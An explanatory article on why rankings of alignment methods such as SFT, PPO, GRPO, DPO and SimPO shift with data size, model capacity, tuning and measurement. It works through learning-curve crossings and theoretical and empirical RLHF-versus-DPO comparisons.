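# Why rankings of alignment techniques change with data scale and domain

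## The methods being ranked and what it means for a ranking to reverse

Alignment techniques are methods for making a language model's responses match what people want from it. Researchers rank them by applying several to the same starting model and scoring the results on a common test. The ranking often depends on the amount of data, the size of the model and the task. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with five techniques and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. SimPO, one of the five, came last among models with 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7% of answers correct, but first among models with 7 billion, with 85.8%.

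### Preference pairs, rewards and the reference policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call the model they are training the policy and write this probability as $\pi(y \mid x)$. Most alignment techniques adjust these probabilities using preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, usually written $y_w$ for the one labeled better (the winner) and $y_l$ for the other (the loser).

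The labels can come from people or from another model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's early work, in which people typically ranked four to nine responses to each prompt and the researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, which overlap heavily, so the number of pairs in a dataset can overstate how much independent information it holds. For some of the data in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) instead sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the highest and the lowest.

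To get from pairs to something a model can optimize, researchers usually assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model also rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), because no three numbers can be ordered that way. People's actual preferences can be circular, and some techniques, such as the DPO variant IPO, drop the assumption that a single score per response can represent pairwise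 preferences.

Given a reward, the obvious move is to train the policy to score as high as possible. The trouble is that a learned reward is only accurate for responses like those it learned from, and a policy that drifts far away can score well on text nobody would want. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

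The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, even when moving away would increase reward.

### What goes into each method and what comes out

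| Method | Goes in | Comes out | Fresh samples in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | Prompts with example responses | A policy | No |
| Explicit reward modelling | Preference pairs | A scorer | No |
| PPO, GRPO | Prompts, a scorer, usually a reference policy | A policy | Yes |
| DPO | Preference pairs, a reference policy | A policy | No |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | A policy | No |
| Reranking | An unchanged model, a scorer | One chosen response per prompt | No training of the model |

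Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in them, weighting all tokens equally. The data contain no bad responses, so training doesn't specifically lower the probability of any particular mistake. Many rankings include SFT as a method, and it is also the usual first step for the other methods, since the SFT model normally serves as their reference policy.

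An explicit reward model is a separate network that maps a prompt and a response to a number. Developers often start from the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single value. They fit this network to the preference pairs by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, the negative log-likelihood of the observed labels under the Bradley-Terry model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits such a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it.

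The usual algorithm for that second stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a value model estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text. The advantage is the outcome minus this estimate. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips the update. With the clipping parameter at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage contributes no further gradient once its probability has risen by 20% since the policy wrote the sample. Wang and colleagues count four models that PPO holds in memory at once, which are the policy, reference, reward and value models.

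Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and the prompt provides no training signal. This is one reason GRPO runs often draw many more samples per prompt than PPO runs, a difference that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes to the advantage being purely relative. In mathematics and coding, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model.

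PPO and GRPO are online methods: they train on fresh samples from the current policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is offline in its standard form and trains on a fixed set of pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same objective that RLHF uses, and the derivation is short. If the reward is known and the policy can be any distribution at all, the best policy is

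$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

That is, take the reference policy, boost each response according to its reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

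The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Put the trainable policy $\pi$ where $\pi^*$ stood, and write $\hat r(x,y)$ for what remains, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The result is a loss with no reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

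The implicit reward $\hat r$ measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference did. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. The implicit rewards differ by 0.14, and the policy's implied probability that the label is correct is 53%. To reach 95%, the winner's probability relative to the loser's must grow by a factor of about six trillion. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so across 200 tokens a relative shift of about 16% per token is enough. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly.

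Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward, written in this form, expresses the same preferences. With unlimited data, perfect optimization and a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, RLHF and DPO would reach the same policy, and neither would rank above the other. Any difference between them must therefore come from conditions the derivation leaves out. Real datasets are finite, optimizers stop before reaching the optimum, and real models are often misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters represents the true reward or the best policy. The two methods also train on different responses.

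SimPO changes the implicit reward. Meng and colleagues pointed out that DPO trains a ratio to the reference policy, while at the time of use there is no reference policy, only the model's own probabilities. In their experiments only about half of the training pairs ended up with the winner more probable per token than the loser, even after DPO training. SimPO therefore scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

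$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's. The score is divided by length because longer texts have lower total probability. A good answer of 100 tokens with a total log-probability of −80 scores below a poor answer of 50 tokens at −50 if one compares totals, but above it if one compares averages (−0.8 against −1.0). The formula has no reference policy, so $\beta$ no longer keeps the policy close to one. It only scales the score, and good values are quite different from DPO's. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5.

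Reranking, or best-of-N, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model generates N responses, a scorer rates them, and the user gets the top one. Raising N strengthens the selection, somewhat as lowering $\beta$ does in training, but it takes extra computation on every prompt, whereas training happens once. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes some hybrid methods that select the best of K responses with a reward model and then fine-tune the policy on the selected ones.

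### Error curves and the crossing point

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define a learning curve as a method's expected error on new data as a function of the number of training examples, averaged over the training sets one might have drawn. A common formula for it is a power law with an offset:

$$E(n) = a + b\,n^{-c}$$

The floor $a$ is the error that no amount of data removes, because the labels are noisy or the method is misspecified. The coefficient $b$ sets the initial size of the error that data can remove, and $c$ sets how fast that error shrinks as data is added.

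Methods A and B are invented examples. A has $a = 0.20$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. B has $a = 0.10$, $b = 3$ and $c = 0.5$, so it starts worse but has a lower floor. The last column shows a variant of B with its floor raised to match A's.

| Examples | A | B | B with a floor of 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

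The curves for A and B cross at $n = 400$, where $0.10 = 2/\sqrt{n}$. A researcher with 100 examples would recommend A and one with 10,000 would recommend B, even though both had measured correctly.

The crossing point is sensitive to the difference between the floors. If B's floor were 0.15 instead of 0.10, the curves would cross at 1,600 examples, and if it were 0.19, at 40,000. Halving the difference quadruples the data B needs to catch up. A crossing point measured on one dataset with one model is therefore poor evidence of where the same two methods would cross on another dataset or with another model. Two curves with the same floor also cross if the one that starts worse falls faster. For example, $n^{-0.25}$ and $3n^{-0.5}$ meet at 81 examples.

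Viering and Loog report that the power law often fits well, but in one study they cite, covering 121 datasets, an exponential curve fit best on 64 and the power law on only 13. They conclude that no single formula fits every learning curve, and on some curves performance even gets worse with more data. A crossing extrapolated from a fitted formula therefore needs to be checked at the larger data size.

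The horizontal axis can also be model size, training compute or the number of responses drawn for reranking. Different tasks or media, such as arithmetic and image generation, do not lie on a scale, so a reversal between them has no crossing point, and we can only compare the order of the methods in each domain.

### Crossings, ties and faulty measurement

In a true crossing, each method is clearly better at a different end of the range, so a method chosen at one end will do worse than the alternative at the other. In the example above, someone who picks A at 100 examples and stays with it will have 8 points more error at 10,000 than if they had switched.

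A lead that shrinks to a tie is a much milder change than a reversal. Against the variant of B with the higher floor, A leads by 20 points at 100 examples and by 2 points at 10,000, and never falls behind. When the gap is that small, a noisy test can easily rank either one first. Something similar happened when Li moved from GSM8K to MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The five methods compared on both tests, at 1.5 billion parameters, spanned 19.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 0.54 points on MATH, with SimPO rising from fifth place to second. Li describes this as the rankings inverting, but "tie" is a better description because, with 5,000 problems and accuracy near 27%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points, larger than the whole spread.

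The order can also flip because of how the experimenter measured performance, including how answers were scored. Strict scoring of GSM8K accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, while flexible scoring looks for the number anywhere in the response. Li's untrained 3-billion-parameter model got 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. The scoring method also affects SimPO's rise. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO leads SFT by 9.4 points under strict scoring, while Li's figures imply a lead of about 0.6 points under flexible scoring.

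Rankings can also reverse by chance. Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, changing only the random seed, and got 16.5% and 12.4%. KTO, a related method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, scored 15.3%, so the seed alone decided which method was ahead. Tuning can change rankings too. Viering and Loog warn that the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data, so a method tuned once at a small size may fall behind at a large one simply because it was not retuned. Settings can also be wrong from the start. Li ran SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$, at most a twentieth of the value Meng and colleagues recommend.

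### Crossing curves before language models

Rankings of methods also reverse outside alignment. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied crossing learning curves since the 1970s, sometimes calling the crossing the "scissor effect".

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, explained one case mathematically. They compared naive Bayes, which models what the examples in each class look like, with logistic regression, which models only the boundary between classes. Both draw a linear boundary. Given enough data, logistic regression finds the best such boundary, so its error floor is at least as low as that of naive Bayes. But to approach that floor, it needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features. Naive Bayes estimates each feature's frequencies separately, by counting, and under suitable conditions (chiefly that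 most features carry some information about the class) it needs a number proportional only to the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies the requirement for logistic regression by 100 and the requirement for naive Bayes by 2. The extra assumptions in naive Bayes let it reach its floor with fewer examples, but that floor can be higher, which is the pattern of methods A and B above.

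Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Viering and Loog count crossings in 7 of them. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly because the datasets were too small, according to Ng and Jordan. That may be right, but the same data cannot test it. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, ran further experiments and simulations and doubted that the two regimes are so reliable.

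*Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) provides broader evidence. It compared logistic regression with decision trees, which can represent far more complicated boundaries, on 36 datasets ranging from about a thousand examples to two million. The learning curves crossed on 15 datasets, and one method led at every training size on only 14. On a dataset of patents, the trees took the lead only after 100,000 training examples. An earlier comparison by Lim, Loh and Shih, with training sets averaging 900 examples, had ranked logistic regression second among 33 algorithms and the tree learner C4.5 seventeenth.

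Perlich and colleagues then worked out how much the choice of dataset sizes could change the overall result, using the same 36 datasets both times. With sizes picked to favour trees, the trees won 22, tied 13 and lost 1. With sizes picked to favour logistic regression, the trees won 8, tied 14 and lost 14.

Which method did better also depended on how easily the classes could be told apart. Where this was easy, trees won on accuracy in 19 of 21 datasets. Where it was hard and the methods differed, logistic regression won in 6 of 10. The crossing point also depended on the metric. On census data, trees overtook logistic regression in accuracy at around 10,000 examples, but at 40,000 they were still behind in ranking cases by probability. One limitation is that the study used C4.5's default settings, although varying an important one on a large, noisy dataset did not change the conclusions.

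Some researchers have reported that learning curves do not cross. Kohavi found in 1996 that on eight of nine datasets, either naive Bayes or decision trees led at every training-set size tested. Viering and Loog mention a similar claim specific to deep learning. Perlich and colleagues' results suggest that a crossing can be missed when the dataset is too small. The deep-learning claim is harder to dismiss, and Viering and Loog do not settle it.

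When learning curves cross, Successive Halving becomes less reliable. This common procedure saves computation by training every candidate on a small sample, dropping the weakest, giving the survivors more data and repeating. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), which presents a database of learning curves, tested it on two groups of five learning algorithms. In the group whose curves rarely cross, it almost always picked the best algorithm or the runner-up. It did so less reliably in the group whose curves cross often, because an algorithm that needs more data to pull ahead can be dropped before it gets that data.

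## How the number of preference pairs changes the order of RLHF and DPO

The equivalence of RLHF and DPO assumes unlimited preference pairs. With a limited number, they may differ in how much they learn from each pair. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) derives how fast each method's error falls as the number of pairs grows. In its formulas, DPO's error starts higher but falls faster, so it drops below RLHF's once there are enough pairs.

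### Two error rates and their crossing point

Nika and colleagues study a simplified problem. A list of $d_R$ numbers, or features, describes each response, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The policy is loglinear, which means that a weighted sum of $d_P$ features gives the logarithm of a response's probability, up to normalization. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, both methods learn from the same $n$ pairs, and both find the exact optimum of their training objectives. The error measure is the gap between the average true reward of the best possible policy and that of the learned one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1. The results are

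$$\text{RLHF gap} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO gap} \approx \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

These expressions omit constants, logarithmic factors, a factor for how well the pairs cover the features, and a term for keeping the policy close to the reference policy.

RLHF and DPO both fit their weights by logistic regression on the differences between winners and losers. With $d$ weights and $n$ pairs, the fitted reward has an error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. In the RLHF proof, the true reward the policy loses is proportional to this error. If the fitted reward is off by 0.1, a policy optimized for it can lose about 0.1 in true reward.

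The DPO proof uses the fact that the penalized objective (reward minus the KL penalty) is smooth and therefore flat at its maximum, so a policy slightly off the optimum loses an amount proportional to the square of its error. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio, so if it is off by $\epsilon$, the policy's log-probabilities are off by about $\epsilon/\beta$. The KL divergence between the learned and optimal policies is then about $(\epsilon/\beta)^2$, and the loss on the penalized objective is $\beta$ times that, or $\epsilon^2/\beta$. Substituting $d_P/n$ for $\epsilon^2$ gives the DPO formula.

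Squaring helps only when the error is small. The DPO loss $\epsilon^2/\beta$ is below the RLHF loss $\epsilon$ exactly when $\epsilon$ is below $\beta$. With few pairs the error is large and RLHF leads, and with many pairs DPO does. If both models have $d$ features, the two gaps are equal at

$$n = \frac{d}{\beta^2}$$

For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the crossing point is 100,000 pairs:

| Pairs | RLHF gap | DPO gap |
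| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

Halving $\beta$ moves the crossing between RLHF and DPO to 400,000 pairs. The crossing also moves if the reward is simpler than the policy, according to the general formula $n = d_P^2/(\beta^2 d_R)$, where $d_P$ and $d_R$ are the numbers of features in the policy and the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, 1,000 policy features and 100 reward features, the crossing would be at a million pairs. Nika and colleagues expect the reward to be simpler than the policy in tasks with several steps, where a simple reward can still require a complicated policy.

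The table shows orders of magnitude at best. At 10,000 pairs, the formula gives DPO a gap of 1.0, the largest possible, so it guarantees nothing and DPO may do much better. The DPO formula also applies only above a minimum number of pairs, which grows at least as fast as $d_P^2$ when the pairs vary along every feature. Nika and colleagues add that $n$ is usually smaller than $d$ for large language models, and RLHF has the smaller gap in that case. But with constants near one, both formulas exceed 1 when $n$ is smaller than $d$, so they are weak evidence for either method.

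### Tuning beta removes the crossing

The calculation holds $\beta$ at 0.1 whatever the amount of data, while a developer can choose it. A low $\beta$ raises DPO's statistical error. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, which costs up to $\beta K$ in true reward, where $K$ is the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference. With $K = 1$, the sum $\beta + d_P/(\beta n)$ is smallest at

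$$\beta = \sqrt{d_P/n}$$

and the DPO gap becomes $2\sqrt{d_P/n}$. That is the same rate as RLHF's. With equal dimensions, the crossing disappears, and only constants separate the methods. For 1,000 features, the best $\beta$ is 0.32 at 10,000 pairs and 0.032 at a million.

The reward lost by staying close to the reference policy also matters if nobody tunes $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 1$, this loss can reach 0.1 at any number of pairs. At a million pairs, that is ten times DPO's statistical gap and three times RLHF's, so a test of true reward might hardly distinguish the two methods. The loss can be reduced further in RLHF because RLHF's statistical error does not depend on $\beta$. Nika and colleagues point out that $\beta$ can effectively be set to zero in RLHF.

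A lower bound gives a further reason to doubt that DPO is inherently faster. Nika and colleagues borrow it to show that RLHF cannot improve on $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, but it applies to any policy learned from $n$ pairs, including one learned by DPO. On the hardest problems, DPO's total loss of true reward therefore cannot shrink as $1/n$, although the part that excludes the loss from staying close to the reference policy can.

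RLHF can also reach the fast rate on the penalized objective. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved that a method that learns an explicit reward needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to get within a small gap $\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ in earlier analyses. For a linear reward, the gap is about $d/(\beta n)$, the same as in the DPO formula. The proof requires the reference policy to produce a wide enough range of responses and the learner to collect its data in two stages, with online sampling instead of one fixed dataset.

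Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of samples for a version of the problem where people rate single responses. The bound is the smaller of two expressions, one for each rate, which are equal when the gap is $\beta$. For a linear reward, that happens at about $d/\beta^2$ samples, which is also the crossing point in the table. So the table may show where a single method passes from the slow rate to the fast one. If RLHF follows the better of the two formulas at every size, DPO catches up at 100,000 pairs but never overtakes it.

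One crossing remains after tuning. If the true reward is not linear, RLHF's guarantee includes a constant that more data cannot remove, $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the largest error of the best linear approximation. DPO's extra term is no larger, and it shrinks if the developer lowers $\beta$ as the data grows. Suppose RLHF has 1,000 reward features and a floor of 0.04 from this constant, while DPO has 4,000 policy features and a well-tuned $\beta$. Ignoring other constants again, the gaps are $\sqrt{1{,}000/n} + 0.04$ and $\sqrt{4{,}000/n}$, and they are equal at 625,000 pairs. Like method B in the earlier example, DPO needs more data but has the lower floor. This result requires the policy class to contain the best policy even though the reward class does not contain the true reward.

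### Why DPO may need more pairs for a simple reward

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about plentiful data. They measure performance on the penalized objective, because both methods aim at it, whereas Nika and colleagues measure only true reward. For a linear problem in which the policy picks a whole response in one step, Shi and colleagues find no difference in the number of samples RLHF and DPO need, because the same weights solve both problems. This finding is more consistent with Zhao and colleagues' result than with a crossing at $d/\beta^2$.

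A difference appears once the policy generates one token at a time. In an invented example with $\beta = 1$, each response has two tokens. The first is A or B, equally likely under the reference policy, and neither has any reward. After A, the second token has a reward of 2 or 0, with equal probability. After B, its reward is always 1. A reward model scores the finished response, so it can assign zero to the first token and depend only on the second.

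The policy chooses the first token before the second. A and B lead to the same average reward, but after A the policy can steer towards the outcome worth 2, so the best policy picks A about 61% of the time. This probability depends on a soft value for each first token, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $\exp(\text{future reward}/\beta)$ under the reference policy. The soft value is 1.43 for A and 1.00 for B. An explicit reward model doesn't have to learn these values from the preference pairs, but DPO does, because the probabilities it trains depend on them.

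Shi and colleagues built a two-token task in which this makes learning harder:

1. The first token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them directly affect the reward. Such a reward is sparse.
2. The reward for the second token depends on one further feature, whose weight both methods already know.
3. The value of that further feature depends partly on a mixture of all $d$ features of the first token.
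4. The reward model receives the further feature as an input. It has nothing to learn about the mixture, and only $k$ of its unknown weights differ from zero.
5. The soft value of the first token includes the whole mixture. DPO has to add it to the sparse weights, and the sum generally has $d$ nonzero weights.

Finding $k$ relevant weights among $d$ takes about $k \log d$ pairs, while estimating $d$ unrelated weights takes about $d$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, that is about 69 pairs against 1,000. With $n$ pairs, the squared errors of the learned rewards are about $(k \log d)/n$ and $d/n$. Both fall as $1/n$, so their ratio stays constant and they never cross, although the absolute difference shrinks towards zero.

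RLHF's advantage depends on how the reward model is trained. Reaching $k \log d/n$ requires searching for the best set of $k$ features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. Penalizing the size of the weights is efficient, but guarantees only $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. In the example, this is below $d/n$ up to about 14,500 pairs. Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO cannot beat $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is above roughly $d^2$, or a million pairs, where the efficient method's guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. The proof therefore establishes an advantage only for the impractical search. The standard reward-model loss uses neither the search nor the penalty, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored their estimators to the task.

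The saving also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model on frozen features can use only 4.2% to 7.5% of them. With 4,096 features and 5% in use, $k \log d$ is about 1,700, so the saving would be about 2.4-fold, compared with fourteenfold in the example. The theorems do not extend directly to responses of three or more tokens, but the underlying argument does, because the soft value still combines the reward with the reference policy's behavior at every later token.

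Shi and colleagues tested the prediction on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), then trained it separately with DPO and as an explicit reward model. They used between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs for each type of label, with three random seeds. Both kinds of model reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both types of label.

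This result supports the claim that explicit reward models need less data, but it doesn't show which of the two theories is right, because both predict that RLHF does better when pairs are few. If we take $d$ to be the 1,280 features in GPT-2-large's final layer and assume $\beta = 0.1$, the formula from Nika and colleagues puts the crossing at 128,000 pairs, far beyond the 9,000 in the test. The experiment also compared learned rewards, not the policies trained on them. Shi and colleagues used one learning rate for both methods and did little tuning, so some of the difference could come from settings that suited the reward model better.

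The analyses agree that RLHF has an advantage over DPO when the reward is simpler than the policy. Nika and colleagues define simpler as having fewer features, while Shi and colleagues find that RLHF can have an advantage even when the numbers of features are equal. On large datasets, Nika and colleagues predict that DPO overtakes RLHF if $\beta$ is fixed, but Shi and colleagues predict that RLHF's lead shrinks towards a tie. Shi and colleagues' prediction looks more credible for models that can represent both the reward and the best policy, because the other depends on leaving $\beta$ untuned and on a slower rate for RLHF that Zhao and colleagues improved. If the reward model is misspecified, DPO can still overtake RLHF.

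### Measured effects of training-set size

Few experiments vary the number of preference pairs for several methods. Shi and colleagues test only the learned reward, and the other studies compare offline methods with one another or with SFT. None of them trains complete RLHF and DPO policies at a series of dataset sizes, so the change in order that Nika and colleagues calculated has not been tested in language models.

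The clearest measured reversal is between SFT and DPO. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) varied the split between SFT examples and preference pairs within fixed totals of 100 to 20,000 training examples. Its more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, covered summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Below about 1,000 examples, using only SFT examples worked best. Above that, the best mixtures generally had a larger share of preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them for SFT, did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. The pattern was similar with KTO in place of DPO.

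The cause seems to be the starting model more than a difference in statistical rates. When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO to a base model without SFT, its math performance improved only modestly, even with 10,000 pairs. They read 50 responses by hand and found that the base model often answered in a word or a phrase. DPO alone produced some step-by-step reasoning but not the required format. Moving 10% of the examples to SFT fixed this. DPO penalizes departures from the reference policy, so it works better when the reference already writes in roughly the right style. Lowering $\beta$ also helped slightly. The threshold of 1,000 examples therefore probably depends on how far the base model's style is from what the task requires, and a model that already follows instructions might have a lower one.

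With the smallest datasets, preference training may add almost nothing. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) applied DPO after SFT to sonnet writing and scored the results with chrF, which measures overlap with reference text. DPO added 0.19 points with 97 pairs and 0.28 with 65. It added nothing with 325 pairs, but those covered only 65 prompts, with several rejected continuations for each, so they overlapped heavily. The differences are too small to rank the three sets.

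Other comparisons show no reversal. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared DPO with a variant, RPO, that constructs its preference pairs differently. On one measure of instruction following, DPO scored 80.6 with 5,000 pairs, 80.9 with 15,000 and 80.3 with 20,000. RPO scored 83.5 with 5,000 and 82.1 with 15,000. RPO led throughout, and tripling the data did not improve its score. Both methods may already have been close to their limits at 5,000 pairs. If so, any crossing caused by different learning rates would have to occur with fewer pairs.

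In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared four offline methods: DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO. CPO drops the reference policy and adds an SFT term to the loss. They started from a Mistral 7B model that had already undergone SFT and trained it on subsets of 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of chat responses. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 160 questions, all four methods did best with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs, and KTO scored highest.

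The formulas above cannot explain that result, since in all of them the error keeps falling as pairs are added. Saeidi and colleagues suggest that most of the alignment happens during SFT, which leaves little to gain from the preference pairs. That would explain a plateau but not a decline. If the number of passes stays the same, a larger set means more updates, so the policy may drift further from the SFT model. If so, a smaller learning rate or a larger $\beta$ might remove the decline. A comparison that used all 63,000 pairs would have tested each of the four methods past its best point.

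The effect of adding pairs also depends on how researchers build them. In many datasets the winner is the best of N sampled responses and the loser is one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the better choice of N changes with the amount of data. A larger N widens the quality gap between the two responses, so each label is more informative. But it also concentrates the winners near the top. The best of 2 random candidates ranks on average above 67% of all responses, and the best of 16 above 94%, so the reward model has few pairs from which to learn the order of the responses in the middle. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful, and their experiments on synthetic and real preferences support this. Two studies with 10,000 pairs each may therefore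 be at quite different points on the learning curve if one drew 2 candidates per prompt and the other 16.

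## Reward model and policy capacity, and the changing verdict on DPO and PPO

More preference pairs reduce sampling error, but they don't expand what a model can represent. Even with unlimited pairs, how RLHF and DPO rank depends on the reward class (the rewards the reward model can represent) and the policy class (the distributions over responses the policy can represent).

### When RLHF and DPO give the same policy

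Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods return the same policy for any number of pairs if three assumptions hold. The explicit reward model and the policy's implicit reward must cover the same set of reward functions, both methods must optimize exactly, and the policy class must contain the policy that fits the pairs best among all possible policies.

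Both methods fit a reward to the same labels with the same loss, so if both choose from the same set, they choose the same reward. RLHF then has to turn this reward into a policy, and it uses no further labels to do so. If the reward is $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the usual objective simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{DPO}})$$

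The right-hand side is largest when $\pi$ equals the DPO policy, so reinforcement learning ends where DPO already was.

Shi and colleagues proved a related result for unlimited pairs. Both methods find the best policy if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the best policy, even if the two classes differ.

Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same SFT model, but Shi and colleagues point out that the policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, because it also has to represent the soft value of every unfinished response. Reward models are sometimes much smaller than the policy, however. OpenAI's early work on instruction following paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

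### Four combinations of reward model and policy

Shi and colleagues analyzed the cases where one or both classes are too small, still assuming unlimited pairs and exact optimization. One of their examples, with numbers filled in, covers all four combinations. A prompt has three possible responses. A and B each have reward 1, and C has reward 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.1$.

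An adequate policy can assign any probabilities. The weak policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and assigns probabilities in the proportions

$$A : B : C = e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$$

It can't raise A and B together. The weak reward model has the same limitation and can only give the three responses rewards of $\phi$, $-\phi$ and 0. The table shows each method's average true reward minus the KL penalty.

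| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO | General result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate | Adequate | 0.96 | 0.96 | Tie |
| Adequate | Too weak | 0.89 | 0.67 | RLHF at least as good |
| Too weak | Adequate | 0.67 | 0.96 | DPO at least as good |
| Too weak | Too weak | 0.67 | 0.67 | Either can lead |

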